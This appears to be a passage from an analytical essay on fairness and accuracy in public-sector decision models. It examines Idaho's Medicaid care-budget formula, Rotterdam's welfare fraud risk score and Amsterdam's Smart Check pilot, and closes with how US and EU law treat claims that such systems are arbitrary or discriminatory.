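The numerical part of the argument is doubtful because the ratio formula can be far off. It is exact when the share of positives with the feature equals the share of negatives without it, as in the hospital example. But in half of the datasets that Delzer and Bender constructed, 50% of one class and 2% of the other had the feature. For these datasets, the formula gives a ratio of about 2.8, while the actual ratio is 25.

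One of Mehta's pairs matches celebrity photographs with census income records. The theorem doesn't cover this pair because the two are different kinds of input. Mehta reports a 3.7-point difference in worst-group accuracy for the pair, but elsewhere gives 47.2% for the photographs and 71.2% for the income records under ordinary training, which are 24 points apart.

The theorem also fails in a simple case where a lender's model labels every applicant in one city correctly. In a second city, half of the applicants resemble those in the first and get correct labels, and the model mislabels the rest, whatever their group. Among people with the same true outcome, the label doesn't depend on group in either city, so the measure is zero in both. The overlap is one half. The theorem therefore implies that worst-group accuracy is the same in the two cities, but it is 100% in the first and 50% in the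 second.

The definition holds despite these objections. A model that relies on drains and a model that violates equalized odds have the same kind of fault, because among cases with the same true label, their predictions depend on something they should not.

### Which groups matter

Mehta's measure can be calculated for bookshelves, drains or race, but patterns with equal values can do very unequal harm. The reasons to care more about one than another have to come from outside the formula. An applicant who learns about the bookshelf can move her chair, and the next employer may not use the same software. Her race stays the same from one decision to the next, and a disadvantage in hiring may add to others in housing and credit.

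The measure also treats the recorded outcome as the true label, so it could be zero even for the health system's model that predicted cost instead of need.

Choosing the wrong attribute A also causes practical problems. Mehta warns that developers who treat a spurious feature as a protected characteristic may use the wrong method and make the problem worse, as badly chosen groups did in some of Alloula's experiments.

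The groups that matter are not always on a standard list. Patients with an untreated collapsed lung are not a protected group in any law, but a model that relies on chest drains to detect the condition fails them most. Developers can train a model to do as well as possible on whichever of the groups they know about it serves worst. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that there is always at least one group such that, if developers leave it off their list, either ordinary training would have met their goal equally well or the method can produce a model that serves that group worse than ordinary training does.

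Developers may not be able to list every relevant group before they start using the model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the medically important groups changed with new variants, vaccination, earlier infections and treatment, so a model tuned to the groups that were important in the first months could have worked poorly for patients in groups that emerged later.

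## Three benefit systems read under both framings

Agencies rarely let outsiders examine the models they use on claimants. A lawsuit gave outsiders access to a formula that set care budgets in Idaho, and public records requests gave them access to two Dutch models that selected welfare recipients or applicants for investigation. People objected to all three for both bad statistics and unequal treatment.

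### Idaho's care budgets

Medicaid is an American public health programme, mainly for people on low incomes, which states run within federal rules. In Idaho it gives adults with developmental disabilities who could live in an institution a yearly budget for the help they need to live at home instead. In 2011 the state cut many of these budgets. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, Stanley (2017) interviewed the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who took up the complaints. People had told the lawyer of sudden cuts of 20% or 30%, and when he asked how the state had calculated the new budgets, officials said the formula was a trade secret.

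In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, sixteen participants sued on behalf of about 3,600. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled on the formula in the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016).

The formula predicted a sum of money, not a label, so it had no false positives or false negatives. Its error for each person was the difference between the budget and the cost of the help they needed. An assessor filled in a form covering needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing. The software started from a constant and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other answers in the same way.

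The state built the formula from participants' records for 2009 and 2010, and lost most of them on the way.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| All records | 3,512 |
| After removing plainly wrong records | about 2,200 |
| After removing records whose Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems | about 1,570 |
| After removing other incomplete or unbelievable records, including a budget of $24 million | 998 |
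| Usable by the statistical software | 733 |

The judge put the loss at 66%, which fits if the starting point is the 2,200 or so records left after the first cut. The state lost 79% of all 3,512 records.

The state replied that the final sample was still statistically significant, which addresses only its size. Losing records at random would have roughly doubled the estimation error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size (√(3,512/733) ≈ 2.2). But the losses were not random. The state's own analyst found far too few records from the region around Caldwell and blamed a change in record-keeping there. More records with the same gaps would not have corrected this. The judge also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

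Nobody can say how much of any one shortfall came from overfitting, because nobody refitted the formula on other data. The state knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. A programme manager testified that lawyers had advised the state to stop testing during the lawsuit.

State officials expected the formula to give 10% to 15% of participants too little. The manager connected these shortfalls with how much help people needed, so they probably fell hardest on those who needed the most help. When staff still reviewed budgets on request, they raised 62% of the ones they reconsidered. The people who asked for a review were probably worse off than most, so 62% is not the formula's overall error rate. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but hundreds of people could still have received too little.

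The state had abolished those reviews, and the appeal that remained was hard to use. Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no rule defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Participants could not bring their scored assessment booklets to the hearing. And 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them.

The judge held that the formula's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", which violates the constitutional guarantee of due process. The state had 90 days to file plans to improve the formula and test it regularly, define "health and safety", let participants use the booklet, and find each of them someone who could help with an appeal.

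The discrimination claim failed. The plaintiffs argued that the state capped their budgets but not those of people in institutions or with other disabilities. The judge found that every state programme has a budget and that the law's wording did not single the plaintiffs out. The judge did not decide whether a cut would push a particular plaintiff into an institution, which federal disability law may forbid.

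An audit by race and sex could have shown equal shortfalls in every group, and the formula would have passed. A comparison by region would have been more useful. According to Stanley, the state had already found differences between parts of Idaho in its own tests that it couldn't explain. Fixing only the statistics would also have been incomplete, because even a well-built formula gives some people too little, and they need an appeal that works.

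### Rotterdam's risk score

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model to estimate how likely each recipient was to have broken the rules, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some investigators searched people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, along with training data that the city had disclosed by accident. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the newsroom's tests.

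The model used 315 variables and 500 decision trees. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the variables were caseworkers' subjective judgements. One field recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

Despite all this detail, the model was barely useful. The city's evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, often by mistake. At that rate, a 50% improvement means that about 32 of every 100 people the model picked would have broken a rule and 68 would not. The curve that plots correct flags against wrong ones was close to the line for pure chance. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

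The training data help to explain why. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, and about half had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks. The city had chosen some people at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in sweeps of a particular group, such as all the men in one postcode. If it had chosen most of the women after tips and most of the men at random, women would look more likely to break rules even if they weren't, and every model retrained on such data would learn the same false pattern.

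The data also contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880. If half of a group breaks the rules, a sample of 52 can estimate that share to within about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 880 to within about 3. Yet age was by far the most important variable, and scores fell steadily with age, so young people got the highest scores even though the model had very little data about them. The model may have learned this pattern from older recipients and extended it to young ones.

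To isolate the effect of sex, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. The model put people in the top-risk group 1.25 times as often when they were set to female. People were 2.22 times as likely to be put there with weak Dutch as with strong Dutch. Parents were overrepresented in the top group by a factor of about 1.7, but setting everyone to have one child raised the chance by a factor of only 1.09, so most of the overrepresentation came from other characteristics associated with parenthood.

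These figures show how often the model flagged each group, not how often it was wrong. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing who had broken no rule, and Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations, citing privacy. Those results would not have been enough on their own, because they covered only people the city had investigated, and it had investigated men and women for different reasons. A fair comparison needs the results for the people chosen at random, and the journalists did not know who they were.

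The model's score was only slightly better than chance, so we can roughly estimate how much more often it flagged innocent women than innocent men. If the score had no connection with rule-breaking within either sex, the model would flag innocent women as often as women in general, and the same for men. In the experiment, about 11.3% of people set to female and 9.0% of people set to male landed in the top group, so innocent women would be flagged about 1.25 times as often as innocent men. The real score had some connection with rule-breaking, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

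The complaint that ended the system was about bias against groups. In April 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy (a stand-in variable) for ethnic origin, a protected characteristic. The trade union FNV and the civil rights coalition Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the council to stop profiling until it knew whether this was lawful. The city changed the variables four times but could not remove the bias, and it suspended the model later that year. It also acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

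Comparing only how the model treated groups would have missed its weak evidence on age. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) gives an independent committee's advice on which of Rotterdam's variables a city could properly use. The committee rejected sex, postcode, low literacy and number of children, and accepted age. It considered discrimination and relevance but left data quality to existing rules, so it approved the variable on which the model had the least evidence about young people.

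People with weak Dutch may really make more mistakes on forms. If so, a larger, cleaner dataset would confirm the pattern, and a developer who checked only whether it held on new cases would have kept it and missed the fairness problem with language.

Rotterdam's plans for a successor addressed both complaints. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city would train the new model only on data about people it had picked at random, use a technique it could explain to residents, and guard against proxies. In the meantime, it was selecting people for investigation at random.

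### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch learned that their government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. Smart Check screened new welfare applications and flagged those an investigator should examine. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* follows the model through each stage of testing.

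The city chose a type of model that people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It limited the model to 15 variables, leaving out sex, nationality, age and obvious proxies such as postcode. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted data protection officers, the firm Deloitte and a council of welfare recipients, and measured its caseworkers' bias for comparison. The council opposed the project throughout.

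Tests of the first model showed a bias against people without Dutch nationality, but its size depended on the measure.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, because a larger share of its flags against them were wrong.

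The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group, the same kind of figure that Cooper and colleagues published. But this measure also depends on what share of the group is innocent. The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch did not merit investigation. With those proportions, if the city had made the shares of wrong flags exactly equal, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been 53/40, or about 1.3, times as likely as an innocent Dutch one to be flagged.

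To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that did not merit investigation. Non-Western nationality and traits correlated with it then became weaker predictors that a case merited investigation. Before the reweighting, the model had wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Afterwards, the two rates were almost the same.

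The model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that gap widened. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also widened. When groups differ in the share of people who merit investigation, an imperfect model can't satisfy every fairness measure at once, but a more accurate model may narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

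In the city's tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, a public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

| | Nationality: whom it wrongly flagged more | Sex: whom it wrongly flagged more |
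|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested on earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations, but it flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding those that deserved scrutiny. The threshold for flagging was probably too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people.

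In the data behind the first table, the model caught about 44% of the Dutch applicants who merited investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. If those rates held among 1,000 new applicants, 70 of whom merited investigation, the model would flag roughly 31 of those 70 and 241 of the other 930. About 89% of its flags would then be wrong, compared with 40% in the table.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

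In Amsterdam, too, the complaint about groups prevailed. The city's fairness tests found a bias that a check of overall accuracy would have missed, and they also revealed bias among caseworkers, which nobody had measured. But the tests did not prepare the city for a change in how many people merited investigation, which a higher threshold could have offset. Neither the fairness tests nor an accuracy check addressed the welfare recipients' objection that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

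### Why the bias reversed

The new gaps could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women (22% more), the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Lighthouse Reports made eight such comparisons, by sex, nationality, parenthood and age, and correcting for that many tests would make even the second gap inconclusive. The counts the city gave the newsroom would show which case is closer to the actual one.

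Another possibility is that the correction overfit, because developers had tuned the weights to remove a gap in one set of applications. That could explain why the model became biased against Dutch applicants, but it doesn't easily explain the change for women, because the city corrected only for nationality. The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often before the pilot, then wrongly flagged women more often during it.

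This suggests a shift, meaning that the live applicants differed from the earlier ones in ways that mattered to the model. The model had learned from people whom officials already thought worth investigating, but in the pilot it scored everyone who applied, and the share who merited investigation was different. The pilot's pattern also matches the caseworkers' pattern, so some types of application from women and Dutch nationals may look suspicious to both people and models without being wrong, though nobody has tested this.

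How developers split their data can create the same effect. openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes a model that looked heavily biased when its developers trained it on older cases and tested it on newer ones. When they mixed old and new cases before splitting them, the average gap in false positive rates, measured as a distance from equal ratios, fell from 0.40 to 0.16. The 0.16 figure is a better guide to how the model treats cases like its training data, though 0.40 may be a better guide to what happens after launch.

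Running both versions of Smart Check on the same pilot applications would distinguish between the two explanations. If the first version was also biased against Dutch applicants there, the applicants had changed. If it was still biased against non-Dutch applicants, the reweighting had overcorrected. The city would also need to investigate a random sample of the people neither version flagged to estimate how many problems each version missed in each group.

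### What the law asks of each complaint

In the United States, a person can challenge a public decision as arbitrary without comparing their group with another. The US District Court for the District of Idaho applied a test from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 Supreme Court case. The test requires a judge to weigh what the person could lose, the risk that the procedure wrongly takes it away and how much a better procedure would reduce that risk, and what the better procedure would cost the government. Idaho failed the test because the sums at stake were large, errors were frequent, and the remedies were cheap. The judge added that the formula did not have to be perfect.

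The claim depends on having something legally protected to lose, such as a benefit the state already owes. It fits the Dutch systems less well because they selected people to investigate and did not set payments. An innocent person who went through an intrusive investigation but kept the full benefit would find it harder to show a loss of property.

A claim that a neutral rule harms one group more is much weaker in American law. Since Washington v. Davis, also from 1976, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection has required proof that officials intended to discriminate. Some statutes, notably on jobs and housing, forbid unjustified harm to a group even without intent. Federal regulations also banned unequal effects by race in programmes that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private people cannot sue under those regulations, which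 left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop pursuing such cases as far as the law allows, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on unequal effects from its own regulations. Workers can still sue employers, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. But a Medicaid participant with evidence like Rotterdam's would have a better chance with a claim that the formula was unreliable than with a claim that it harmed one race more.

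European law gives the group complaint more force. Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers social protection, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. No one has to prove intent, but the government can defend the rule by showing that its aim is legitimate and its means are appropriate and necessary. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent adviser to the government, has concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. According to Gemeente Rotterdam, Dutch courts allow cities to use risk profiles if the outcome does not discriminate.

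Under the legal test, no fixed number, such as a gap of five points, makes a rule unlawful. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure where statistical measures of bias overlap with the legal test and where they differ.

A European claimant can also challenge the decision itself. El Aazani and colleagues note that Dutch administrative law and the EU's data protection regulation require cities to explain such decisions, and their committee thought Rotterdam's type of model too complex to meet that duty. Accurate records matter too. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of someone who used to have too much money to qualify for welfare but now qualifies. If the city hasn't updated the file, an algorithm will classify the person as ineligible.

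Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must examine those data for bias. Idaho's 733 records and Rotterdam's 52 young people would both have been hard to defend under this rule. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

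Under the directive, a city defending a rule has to show that the rule works, so a model's accuracy becomes evidence in a discrimination case. Rotterdam would have had to argue that scoring people partly on their Dutch skills was an appropriate and necessary way to find rule-breaking, even though the city's own evaluation had found the model little better than chance. Its audit office had also reported that the city never checked whether its algorithms did better than the methods they replaced.
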